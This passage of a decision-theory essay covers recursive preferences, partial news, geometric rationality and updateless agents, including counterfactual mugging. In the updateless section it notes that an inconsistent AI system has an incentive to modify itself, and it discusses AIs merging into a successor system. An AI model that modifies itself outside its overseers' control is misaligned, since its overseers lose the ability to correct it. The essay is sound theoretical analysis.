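| Nothing | Take the million | 0.0582 | 0.0582 |
| Nothing | Take the gamble | 0.0605 | 0.0558 |

Like most people, Carla prefers a₁ to a₂ and a₃ to a₄ when she chooses among single lotteries. At the urn, in both trees, she announces that she will take the million and then takes it.

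Bradley and Stefánsson think she is right to value the two versions differently. If a white ball is drawn from the urn, she can rule out both risk and regret by taking the million. She can't do this with the single lotteries a₃ and a₄, because she has to choose when she will probably get nothing either way. A plan in the tree therefore differs from its one-shot counterpart in what she will know when she chooses, and she cares about that difference.

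### Paying to know sooner

Economists mostly use recursive preferences to describe how people spend money over many years. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin's widely used formula gives the value V of present and future consumption as

V = [(1 − β)c^ρ + βm^ρ]^(1/ρ), where m = (E[V′^α])^(1/α)

Here c is consumption now, V′ is the value of everything from the next period on, and m is the certainty equivalent of V′. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. A lower α means more aversion to risk, while a lower ρ means more aversion to uneven consumption over time. In the standard theory of discounted expected utility, α equals ρ, so anyone who dislikes risk must dislike uneven consumption to the same degree.

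Suppose a worker who cannot save or borrow will spend 4 next year and, with equal chances, either 16 or 1 the year after, which is her last. Her employer can tell her the final amount next year or wait until the last year. Let β and ρ both be ½. If she learns next year, the value of her two years will be ((√4 + √16)/2)² = 9 or ((√4 + √1)/2)² = 2.25, and today she takes the certainty equivalent of the two. If she learns only in the last year, she first replaces the 16 or 1 with its certainty equivalent and then combines it with the 4.

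| α | Value today if she learns next year | Value today if she learns in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.60 | 2.84 |
| ½ | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 1 | 5.63 | 6.04 |

She prefers to learn early if α is less than ρ, late if α is greater, and does not care if α and ρ are equal. Economists usually state the condition for early resolution as her relative risk aversion, 1 − α, being greater than 1 − ρ, the reciprocal of her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily she shifts spending between dates. If she learns early, the 4 she is sure of cushions both possible results before her risk aversion applies.

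Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) complain in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* that economists who use recursive utility to explain asset prices have ignored what their numbers imply about timing. They calculate the premium that agents in these models would pay for early resolution of uncertainty.

A simple case shows how large such a premium can be. Let ρ be 0, which the formula allows as a limit, and let the growth of log consumption each year be an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. To learn next year how every later draw will turn out, the agent would give up a share of all her consumption equal to

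1 − exp(αβ²σ²/(2(1 − β²)))

With β = 0.98, σ = 0.03 and a relative risk aversion of 10, the share is about 9 per cent. She would give this up even though her consumption is fixed and the news could not help her plan. Models of long-run risk also include lasting changes in the growth rate, which give her more to learn and raise the premium.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, prove that the standard models cannot in general combine consistency over time, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when risk resolves. They also find conditions under which all three hold when an agent divides wealth between consumption and investments. Outside such cases, a recursive agent with separate attitudes to time and risk has what they call a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution. A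 defender of recursion must maintain either that people have this preference or that attributing it to them is harmless.

### News in instalments

Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, studies people who do not care whether they learn a result early or late, provided they learn it all at once. He gives the example of an anxious student who wants her exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait for it than hear the mark for each question separately.

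Dillenberger connects this dislike of partial news to a static condition. If someone prefers a lottery to a sure sum, mixing both with the same third lottery must never reverse her preference. The condition allows the typical Allais reversal, in which a sure sum loses its appeal once it is no longer sure, and rules out the opposite one. He proves that a recursive chooser satisfies the condition if and only if she always prefers uncertainty to resolve all at once. When she folds back, she replaces each later lottery with a sure sum she values equally, then mixes those sums. Because the sums are no longer certain in the mixture, they lose the advantage that made them as good as the lotteries they replaced.

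The loss can become extreme. Suppose Carla wins a prize with utility 1 if a fair coin lands heads more often than tails in an odd number of tosses. Her chance of winning is one half, however many tosses there are. But if she watches each toss, she values the prospect as if heads had a chance of only one third each time, because she gives tails twice the weight of heads.

| Number of tosses she watches | Value to Carla |
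|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.259 |
| 11 | 0.122 |
| 101 | less than 0.001 |

Dillenberger proves more generally that if people give the better of two prizes less weight than its probability, any lottery can be split into enough stages to bring its value to them as close as one likes to that of the worst prize. He suggests this might help explain why people buy overpriced insurance, and cites a retailer that charged $1.70 a week, nearly $90 a year, to insure a $90 phone.

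Recursive choosers don't always dislike partial news. In an example from Dillenberger that fits Rhoda's rule of squaring probabilities, she has an even chance of getting a utility of 1 or a ticket that pays 2 with probability 0.707 and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth 0.707² × 2 = 1 to her, so she values the two-stage lottery at 1, but the equivalent single lottery at only about 0.854. Yet when the majority of three tosses decides a prize, Rhoda prefers to hear only the final result, because the gamble is then worth 0.25 to her, compared with 0.156 if she watches the tosses.

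### Refusing free information

When orange balls pay nothing, Carla can do better by not looking at the ball. Committing to the gamble and hearing only what she has won is worth 0.0605. If she looks before choosing, her best plan is to take the million, which is worth 0.0582. She would therefore refuse a free look, and might pay someone to draw the ball in another room and play the gamble for her so that she doesn't see the draw. McClennen's sophisticated chooser paid an agent to stop her from changing her mind. Such an agent would not help Carla if she had to watch, because the gamble in two stages is worth only 0.0558.

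Decision theorists often take refusing free information as a sign of irrationality, since an expected utility maximizer can always ignore what she learns. Carla can answer that she refuses it because hearing the news in parts is unpleasant. Complete information avoids this. If she could learn both the colour of the ball and how the gamble would turn out, she would take the gamble exactly when it would win, and her prospects would be worth 0.0661. Dillenberger proves that complete information is always the most valuable kind for a recursive chooser if and only if she prefers uncertainty to resolve all at once.

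This answer works only if Carla actually dislikes partial news. Someone who makes the typical Allais choices but does not mind hearing results in stages cannot use it. Such a person would gain nothing by paying to stay ignorant, and folding back would misrepresent what they want.

### Which contingencies a plan is for

In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) defends cautious choosers without assuming that they prefer ignorance. He argues that critics test people's plans against contingencies they may not have been planning for. His example is an investor in a drug company that is running trials on its only product. She knows that the product has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but not how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad performance.

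The investor prefers a bet that pays $10 million if performance is good or bad to one that pays if it is regular or bad, because she knows that the first bet has a two-thirds chance of winning. But she prefers a bet on regular performance alone to a bet on good performance alone, because she knows that the bet on regular has a one-third chance of winning. The standard example of such preferences in psychology and economics, due to Daniel Ellsberg, uses coloured balls in an urn. If bad performance becomes impossible, the two choices are the same, so a critic can construct the same kind of tree as Raiffa did, in which the investor learns whether performance is bad and, if it is not, chooses between betting on regular and on good.

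Hill replies that the decision maker in this tree expects the company to report only whether performance is bad, but she might also think that it could report nothing. If she judges each bet by the lowest chance of winning that she considers possible, Hill's numbers give the following.

| What she hears | Regular or bad pays | Good or bad pays |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 1 | 1 |
| "Not bad" | 1/3 | 0 |
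| Nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Before any report | 0.39 | 0.53 |

If she planned only for the two reports, the bet on regular or bad would be at least as good in both cases and better in one, so a consistent investor would have to prefer it at the start. Once she also plans for silence, neither bet is at least as good as the other in every case. She can then prefer the bet on good or bad at the start, switch after hearing "not bad", and still have preferences that agree with her plans.

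A critic could insist that the chooser knows exactly what the company will report. Hill proves that, if so, consistency restricts what she can believe at the start, and the permitted beliefs do not produce her preferences. So the critic cannot assume that a consistent person has both these preferences and the simple tree. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reach a similar result for another model of caution about unknown odds. In that model, folding back produces the best initial plan only if nothing is ambiguous at one of the two stages, or if the chooser has a special attitude to ambiguity and her beliefs meet a further condition.

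Hill also argues that an investor turns down a report only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, so the report is not really free. Bradley and Stefánsson use his argument to reject reduction for cautious choosers. Someone who expects news before she bets is in a different position from someone who has to bet now, so the two need not rank the same bets the same way.

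The mother cannot use Hill's defense. She tosses the coin herself and expects to see it land heads or tails, so Benjamin's tree contains exactly the contingencies she planned for.

### The mother folds back

Folding back works well with money because no two different sums are equally good. But the mother finds "Abigail gets the treat" exactly as good as "Benjamin gets the treat". Under compound independence, she can replace any branch with an equally good one without changing the value of the whole. So if she tosses a coin, sees the result and then gives the treat to the winner, she can replace Benjamin's branch with another in which Abigail gets the treat. Abigail then gets it either way, so the toss is worth 0.447, the same as giving her the treat without a toss.

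If she also accepted time neutrality, the assumption that it does not matter when a lottery resolves as long as it resolves all at once, no fair toss could be worth more than a gift. To keep her preference for the coin, she has to distinguish a toss after which she can still act from one after which she cannot. If her neighbour offers to toss the coin and hand over the treat without taking a bite, she has no decision left to make. There is then no later choice to replace, and she can value the neighbour's toss at 0.6.

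Each child has an even chance of getting the treat whether the neighbour or the mother hands it to the winner, yet the mother values one procedure at 0.6 and the other at 0.447. Carla could explain a similar difference by her dislike of partial news. The mother can't explain hers that way, because she cares about the children's chances, and these are the same under both procedures.

If the neighbour is due at six, the mother is in much the same position as when dinner set a deadline. Until then she prefers waiting (0.6) to giving the treat away (0.447), so she grants every request for another toss, and none of her own tosses decides who gets the treat.

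Without the neighbour or any other last stage, folding back does not even determine what a toss is worth. Let v be the value of reaching a point where she can either give the treat away or toss again. A toss leads to the same kind of point whichever way the coin lands, so tossing is also worth v, and

v = the larger of 0.447 and v

Every number from 0.447 upward satisfies this equation. If v is 0.447, tossing is no better than giving, so the mother has no reason to toss a coin. If v is 0.6, she always prefers another toss to giving, because she still expects to get the benefit of a fair toss later. She therefore never gives the treat to anyone, and her actual score is 0.2. The Epstein-Zin formula usually avoids this problem even without a last period, because consumption in each period adds value and the future has a weight below one, whereas a toss gives the mother nothing except through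 what she does afterward.

To value her own toss at 0.6 and keep to its result, she would have to evaluate the whole tree as Machina does, and so give up separability.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore defend the three kinds of chooser differently. They give up reduction for people with Allais's or Ellsberg's preferences, who care about what they will know when they choose. They give up separability for people with Diamond's preference for a fair lottery, who care about a chance that someone had in the past. Benjamin's argument assumes that the first toss no longer matters once it is over, and a mother who gives up only reduction accepts that assumption.

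## Evaluating whole policies: updateless geometric agents

The mother can reject Benjamin's assumption if she chooses policies instead of single acts. A policy specifies what to do in every contingency, and she can rank policies by how good they looked before anything happened. In 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant used this idea to defend a family of preferences that includes hers. His example is a married couple deciding where to live.

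### Garrabrant's definition

Garrabrant starts with a probability distribution P over utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1. A preference over lotteries is geometrically rational if there is some P for which M is at least as good as L exactly when

G_P(E_L[U]) ≤ G_P(E_M[U])

Here E_L[U] is the expected value of the utility function U under lottery L, and G_P is the geometric mean of these expected values, weighted by the probabilities in P. This is the geometric evaluator's rule, with her weights read as probabilities. If P gives all its weight to one utility function, the agent maximizes expected utility. Otherwise, she may strictly prefer a lottery to each of its prizes.

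The geometric evaluator takes a geometric mean over the parties, whereas gamblers who follow the Kelly rule take one over possible results. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and bets on it pay even odds, these gamblers bet 20 per cent of their wealth on heads. This maximizes both the geometric mean of their final wealth and its expected logarithm, so they are expected utility maximizers and satisfy independence.

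People who maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, as the physicist Ole Peters recommends, need not violate independence. Some writers claim that they do, because the bets they accept depend on whether winnings compound. But compounding changes the final wealth a bet leads to, and their ranking of lotteries over final wealth can stay the same. The example therefore doesn't help defend the mother's violation of independence.

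### Atlanta, Boston and California

In Garrabrant's example, Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob wants to live in Boston. Bob has an 80 per cent chance of being offered a job in California next week, which he would like even more than living in Boston. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Garrabrant treats the couple as a single agent. He gives no utilities, but these fit his story.

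| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

If the spouses have equal weight, the product of their expected utilities ranks lotteries the same way as the geometric mean. Without the job, Atlanta scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 and Boston scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they would move to Boston. If the job is a possibility, they have to choose a fallback.

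| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.447 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.384 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but once they mix each city with the same 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer the mixture with Atlanta. This violates independence. Garrabrant explains that Bob already does very well in most outcomes, so it is fair for Alice to have her way in the rest. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of getting the job is more than 1 in 21.

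The couple might also toss a coin. If there is no job in California, their best lottery gives Boston a chance of 8/15. Alice then expects 0.68 and Bob about 0.567, and the product is 0.385, higher than for either city alone. As the job becomes more likely, Boston's chance in the best lottery falls, reaching zero when the job has a chance of 4/9. At 80 per cent, they therefore don't toss for the fallback at all.

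Garrabrant assumes that they will go to California if the offer comes. With these utilities, they could do slightly better by randomizing that choice too. If they took the job about 77 per cent of the time and otherwise moved to Atlanta, they would score 0.461.

### The offer to switch for a penny

A critic can now try to exploit the couple. He lets them choose a policy, and they choose Atlanta as their fallback. When the job falls through, he offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny.

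Suppose the couple update by dropping California from consideration and applying their rule to what can still happen. Boston then scores 0.32 and Atlanta 0.30, so they pay. They end up with the policy that has Boston as its fallback, which they could have chosen for free a week earlier.

The critic can make more by starting the spouses with the Boston policy. Suppose each fee he charges lowers both spouses' utility by 0.01. Before the news, they pay one fee to change their fallback to Atlanta, because this raises their score from 0.384 to 0.434. If the job falls through, they pay a second fee to change it back, because Boston now scores 0.296 and Atlanta 0.287. They have then paid two fees to return to their original fallback. If Bob gets the job, they have paid one fee for a fallback they never use.

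A couple who keep evaluating the whole policy would decline the same offer. Moving to Boston for a penny would change their policy to "California if possible, otherwise Boston, less a penny", which scores slightly under 0.384, while their current policy scores 0.447. In Garrabrant's account, they are happy with Atlanta because Bob did so well in the other possible worlds that he can accept losing out in this one. Since every trade they accept raises the same score, no series of trades can bring them back to where they began with less money.

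A sophisticated couple avoid the critic in a different way. They foresee that they would choose Boston if the job fell through, so they don't treat Atlanta as a feasible fallback. They adopt the Boston policy, score 0.384 and never pay to change it. But they would pay 0.01 each for a lease that tied them to Atlanta, since this would raise their score to 0.434. Like McClennen's sophisticated chooser, they would then be paying for something that a couple who could keep to a policy would have for free.

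### A plan that nobody made

So far, the couple could just be resolute, since they chose Atlanta as their fallback and kept to it. Garrabrant then imagines that they never considered a fallback. Bob gets the offer and they decide to go to California, but overnight the job loses its funding and the employer withdraws the offer. They now have to choose between Atlanta and Boston for the first time.

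Resoluteness gives the couple no guidance, because they have no plan to keep to. Garrabrant's couple are updateless. They reason that they would have chosen Atlanta if they had thought about this possibility in advance, so they go to Atlanta. An updateless agent acts on the policy that was best by her prior view, even after she learns which contingency she is in, and even if she never adopted that policy.

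Machina's formula gives the same answer here without an earlier plan. If the couple hold California fixed as what they would otherwise have had, and give it its original chance of 80 per cent, the formula ranks Atlanta higher. An updateless agent differs in choosing her actions in all branches together, as in Wakker's strategic updating.

She therefore has the same trouble with ties. Suppose a gust of wind drops the mother's treat in Abigail's lap, when it could just as easily have landed in Benjamin's. Leaving the treat where it lands and moving it to the other child divide the chances equally well, so asking what she would have planned does not tell her whether to take it from Abigail. The couple avoid this difficulty only because a single fallback is best. A resolute mother who had announced what the wind would decide would also avoid it, so an actual plan can settle a tie that a hypothetical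 one can't.

### Merging two agents

Garrabrant's way of thinking has a precedent in the online writings of the computer engineer Wei Dai. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares how two AI systems and two companies might cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, or they can merge, which brings the problem of managers who do not serve the owners' interests. Dai suggests that AI systems might find merging much more attractive, because they could build a third system whose utility function is a weighted sum of their own and hand over their assets to it.

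Two months later, he found a case in which they would refuse. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets utility 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets utility 1 if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war.

Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker could merge into one system, which would have a 90 per cent chance of success with paperclips and an 88 per cent chance with staples. If the system maximizes the sum of their utilities, it will always make paperclips, so the staple maker has no reason to agree to the merger. Both could agree to a system that tossed a coin, which would give them chances of 45 and 44 per cent. But an expected utility maximizer cannot value the toss above both of its outcomes.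 A geometric evaluator can, since always making the same item scores zero. Dai concluded that we should not expect AI systems to obey standard decision theory, which he thought was designed for individuals and not for groups.

One reply is that the two AIs could toss a trusted coin and then build a system that cares only about the winner's goal, so nobody would have to build an agent that violates independence. This works like the neighbour who tosses the mother's coin and hands over the treat. The two AIs still prefer the toss to either of its results when they make their agreement, but by the time anyone might want to toss again, the agent in charge has no interest in doing so. The chances need not be equal. An AI that would probably win a war could insist on a higher chance of winning the toss, which amounts to giving that AI a greater weight.

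Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its combination, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, making an attempt worth only 1.35, and would try neither. The AIs know this, so they refuse to merge.

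### From two places to two possible worlds

In 2009 Dai gave another argument against independence in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, this time based on uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you one vaccine and button B another. Button C gives the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C, even though you have no preference between the vaccines.

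The argument from mutual exclusivity doesn't apply to this choice. The original and the copy both exist, so what one receives can affect what it is good for the other to receive.

In the discussion that followed, the programmer Vladimir Nesov argued that the point extends to every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist. Each could produce a little of what it values or more of what the other values. If each serves the other, both expect more of what they value before the toss than if each serves itself. Garrabrant's couple make a similar exchange, in which Alice accepts California if the offer comes and Bob accepts Atlanta if it does not.

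Opponents answered that possible worlds cannot trade, because by the time an agent can act, the other world is no longer possible and nothing done in this one can benefit it. This objection restates dynamic separability. The couple can reply that, like the mother who refuses a second toss, they are carrying out a policy whose value depends on both branches. They need not claim that Atlanta makes anyone better off in California.

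### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov introduced on 19 March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a being that is very good at predicting people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

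*Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Dai published in August 2009, treats the problem as a short computer program in which you start with $100. If you are an agent that pays, you end up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. If you are one that refuses, you have $100 either way. The agent in Dai's theory therefore pays. With these sums, it should pay as long as paying makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict that it would.

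Machina's formula cannot recommend paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, because it holds fixed what you would have had on tails, and that amount depends on what you do now, through Omega's prediction. This dependence also makes the case a more direct motive for updatelessness than the couple's choice of cities. According to the reference article *updateless decision theory*, people who follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay Omega, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The article adds that an AI system with this kind of inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself.

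Dai's agent receives an input, such as "the coin landed heads", and looks for the output that does best across all the possible histories it cares about. It never sets the probability of the other histories to zero. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses everything at once. For every function f from inputs to outputs, it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

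where E ranges over possible histories, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It finds the function with the highest total and, whatever input it receives, returns the output that this function assigns.

The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, aiming for the highest average accuracy score. Its best policy is to give red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. Because this policy specifies a response to each sequence of draws, the agent makes the same predictions as someone who updates.

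### What updatelessness does to independence

An updateless agent can still satisfy the independence axiom. The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* maximizes expected utility, so its ranking of policies satisfies the axiom. It violates dynamic separability instead. A couple who added up their utilities would likewise rank Atlanta (1.3) above Boston (1.2) with or without the chance of a job, whether or not they updated. Dai did, however, describe using expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone solved that problem.

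Garrabrant uses "updateless" more broadly, for any agent that does not forget the other possible worlds after making an observation. He argues that the usual justifications for having a utility function tacitly assume updating. An agent who expects to update can foresee that she will later act against her current ranking, and will want to change herself to prevent this. Garrabrant thinks that being an agent who would not want such a change matters more than updating, so he gives up updating, and with it his reason to accept independence.

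Nesov points out that arguments for expected utility rely on consistency among an agent's choices in many situations. An agent who chooses one policy, once, from ignorance makes only a single choice, which has no others to be consistent with. Updatelessness therefore removes an argument for independence but doesn't provide one against it. The couple still need a reason to multiply their utilities instead of adding them, and Garrabrant's reason is fairness. Updatelessness explains how they can act on that reason without losing pennies.

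### Writing the offer into the utilities

Some critics think that the couple can have both fairness and expected utility. They apply Broome's strategy to a fact about the job market, proposing a single utility function that depends on whether Bob gets the offer. If he doesn't, Atlanta has higher utility than Boston, so the couple would go there without needing to consider what might have happened.

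But "Bob has no offer" is not detailed enough, because it is also true if there was never any job in California, and in that case the couple prefer Boston. Adding that Bob applied does not help. If he had an 80 per cent chance and failed, they prefer Atlanta, but if he had one chance in 30 and failed, they prefer Boston. The utility function would have to mention his chance, which brings back the dependence on the couple's prior beliefs that the critics wanted to keep out of preferences about events in the world.

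Other critics point out that if the couple can toss coins and no other policy would be better for both spouses, then their policy maximizes some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. When they can toss a coin over the job as well as the fallback, the weights are 7 for Alice and 6 for Bob.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the job in prospect (7 and 6) | 8.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
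| Weighted sum with no job (5 and 6) | 6.8 | 6.8 | Not available |

The couple could adopt the weights 7 and 6 on the first day and update like anyone else from then on. They would refuse to pay a penny for Boston, because its weighted sum is lower than Atlanta's. An updateless couple would act the same way as a couple who rewrote their utility function at the right moment.

But the weights come from the geometric rule. Without the job they would be 5 and 6, so Alice counts for more only because of the prospect of California. The sum also gives equal scores to the cities the couple toss between, so if Bob came to like California a little more after they fixed the weights, they would always take the job, just as Dai's merged system always makes paperclips. A couple who used the geometric rule would instead change the coin's odds slightly.

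### Side payments and the choice of zero

Another objection is that the couple should have agreed on insurance instead. Bob could promise to more than make up for Alice's loss if the job falls through and they move to Boston. If such a contract is possible, sticking with Atlanta leaves both of them worse off than they need to be.

If the couple moves from Atlanta to Boston, Alice loses 0.6 and Bob gains 0.5, so Bob cannot compensate her if he can only transfer utility one for one. At that rate, they should choose the place with the highest total utility and divide it as they like. The totals are 1.4 for California, 1.3 for Atlanta and 1.2 for Boston, so they would prefer Atlanta to Boston. If each unit Bob gave up were worth 1.5 to Alice, they would prefer Boston to Atlanta. Whatever the rate, the prospect of a job would not change which of the two cities they prefer.

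Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum. He used the example of choosing where to live because it is hard to compensate someone for such a large decision. His argument therefore covers goods that people cannot easily make up for in other ways. Diamond's and Machina's examples use something indivisible for the same reason.

Even without transfers, the geometric rule has another weakness, which is that its rankings depend on where zero is set on each person's utility scale. Expected utility theory treats two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant. But if we add 1 to all the couple's utilities, then without the job Atlanta scores 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 and Boston scores 1.4 × 1.8 = 2.52. The couple now prefer Atlanta from the start, so the job no longer reverses their preference.

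John Nash's theory of bargaining also maximizes a product, and it sets each party's zero at what they would get without an agreement. For a married couple, that might mean living apart. With three or more parties, the zero point is less clear, since two of them might agree without the third. Garrabrant's approach works best with goods that have a natural zero, such as money, and he acknowledges negative utilities as a limitation.

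### Whether a couple can have preferences

Some critics deny that the couple's rule expresses preferences. They call it a mechanism for collective decisions, which may be well justified in practice but does not compete with expected utility as an account of rationality. They cite Harsanyi's theorem, which they take to show that only a weighted sum of utilities could count as a group's preferences. Garrabrant replies by asking why Bob should be capable of preferences if the couple is not. He thinks that a single person also has several kinds of preferences and has reason to treat them fairly.

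A trader can exploit the rule whatever it is called, since a mechanism that pays to change its fallback and then pays to change it back loses as much money as a person would. But the objection identifies a difference between the couple and the mother. After the job falls through, Bob would rather live in Boston. One critic describes his real choice as "Boston with an upset Alice" or "Atlanta with a contented one", so his promise has changed his options and he is an ordinary agent keeping a contract. On this reading, Alice holds Bob to the policy. The mother has only her own concern for both children to hold her to it, and a single person trying to be fair to different parts of herself also has no one else to enforce the policy.

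### Whose prior, and from when

The couple judge their policy from the week before the decision, when Bob had an 80 per cent chance of getting the job. Suppose they instead judge it from a year before, when they thought there was one chance in 80 that such a prospect would come up, and so one in 100 that Bob would end up with the job. If they can toss coins, their best policy gives Boston an overall chance of about 52 per cent, and it doesn't matter in which circumstances they go there. This policy therefore does not tell them what to do if the prospect arises and then falls through, whereas the policy from a week before tells them to go to Atlanta.

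If they go back even further, to before they met, there is no couple whose utilities they could multiply. Critics have raised the same problem for updateless agents in general. If an agent returns to a state of not knowing who or where it is, it may not know what it cares about either.

Updateless agents also depend heavily on the accuracy of their priors. Suppose the employer had already filled the job, and the couple's 80 per cent was a mistake. Bob would then be giving up Boston in return for a chance he never had. Bradley and Stefánsson, who think that chances are objective and benefit the people who have them, could say that Bob owes nothing, because he received nothing. An agent who judges policies by her prior beliefs still has to count the chance. The mother doesn't have this problem, since nobody disputes the odds of a fair coin.

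Two updateless agents with different priors may never agree. Suppose Alice thought the job had an 80 per cent chance and Bob thought it had a 2 per cent chance. Alice would conclude that the couple's best policy is to choose Atlanta, and Bob that it is to choose Boston. If they updated after the job fell through, both would choose Boston, by 0.32 to 0.30. Because they refuse to update, they still disagree on account of their different estimates of the job's chances, which no longer matter to anyone who looks only ahead.

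Critics developed this worry into a general case against updatelessness in 2024. An agent has to decide in advance which of her later choices may depend on what she learns. Letting more of them depend on it helps her respond to her circumstances but may allow other agents to exploit her, while letting fewer depend on it may leave her stuck with a bad prior. The critics argue that no rule settles this tradeoff independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may commit to policies that clash.

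Defenders answer that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because her policy can be to use it whenever that is worthwhile. Critics accept this and object only that she must judge what is worthwhile by a prior that may be wrong. The defense is therefore strongest when the prior is uncontroversial and everyone starts from the same moment. Both conditions hold when a mother announces what heads and tails mean and then tosses a fair coin in front of her children.

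## Deciding for a group before or after the uncertainty resolves

A group can decide how to share something before it knows what there will be to share (ex ante) or after the uncertainty resolves (ex post). Under some rules for choosing among allocations, its choice depends on when it decides. Economists call this a timing effect. It can make members quarrel over when to decide, because anyone who expects to do better from a late decision has a reason to stall.

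A group that adds up its members' utilities avoids the effect. Harsanyi, whose theory Diamond criticized with his coin example, argued in 1955 that a rational group must do this.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries over social states, each of which describes everyone's situation. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three assumptions:

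- Each person's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, including independence.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- Society respects unanimity, which economists call the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Then, whichever expected utility functions U₁ to Uₙ we use for the people and W for society, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

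W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Under the Pareto principle, society's score depends only on people's expected utilities. An even mixture of two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two. Society also maximizes expected utility, so its score for the mixture is the average of its scores for the two lotteries. Because the score always preserves averages in this way, it must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

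Amartya Sen objected that this sum need not be utilitarian. An expected utility function represents how someone ranks lotteries and may not measure how well off she is. If each person's utility were the square root of her well-being, adding up utilities would favour the worse off. Sen's objection does not help the mother, because the sum is linear in the probabilities whatever the utilities measure, so it never ranks a lottery above all its outcomes. The geometric evaluator respects unanimity, and her children can be expected utility maximizers, so she has to reject the assumption that society satisfies independence.

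The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose two children each have a snail, and each is 80 per cent sure that their own will win a race. Their mother can give each child a biscuit, worth 0.7, or give the treat to the child whose snail wins, which is worth 1 to the winner and leaves the loser with 0.2. Each child expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 from the race, so both prefer the race to the biscuits. Yet whichever snail wins, their utilities will add up to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the biscuits.

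Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem breaks down when people disagree about the odds. Suppose two people and their society each maximize expected utility by their own probabilities, and society respects unanimity. If the two people have different utility functions and agree about at least one pair of options, they must have the same probabilities. A society whose members disagree about the odds must therefore choose between respecting their unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves and maximizing its own expected utility. The rest of this section assumes that everyone agrees on the odds.

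### Myerson's conditions on timing

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, approached the question through choices instead of rankings. A problem is a set of utility allocations that a group could bring about. The set is convex, so the group can also have any average of two available allocations, for example by tossing a coin, and comprehensive, so the group can always lower any member's utility. A social choice function F picks one allocation, F(S), from each problem S.

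Suppose the group will face problem S with probability p and problem T otherwise. If it decides in advance, it chooses a plan with one allocation for each problem, and the expected utilities it can reach form the mixed problem pS + (1 − p)T. Myerson's linearity condition is

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T)

Everyone then expects the same from an early decision as from a late one, so nobody can gain by delaying or hurrying the agreement (Baris 2012, *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*). Concavity is a weaker condition. It requires only that everyone expect at least as much from an early decision as from a late one, so that the group can agree unanimously to decide early.

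The example uses a fair coin and two problems, S and T. In S, two people can each have a utility of up to 1, but their utilities cannot add up to more than 1. In T, person 1 can have up to 1 and person 2 up to 0.1, and neither limits the other. Each pair below gives person 1's utility first.

| Rule | Choice in S | Choice in T | Expected if the group waits | Expected if it decides first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
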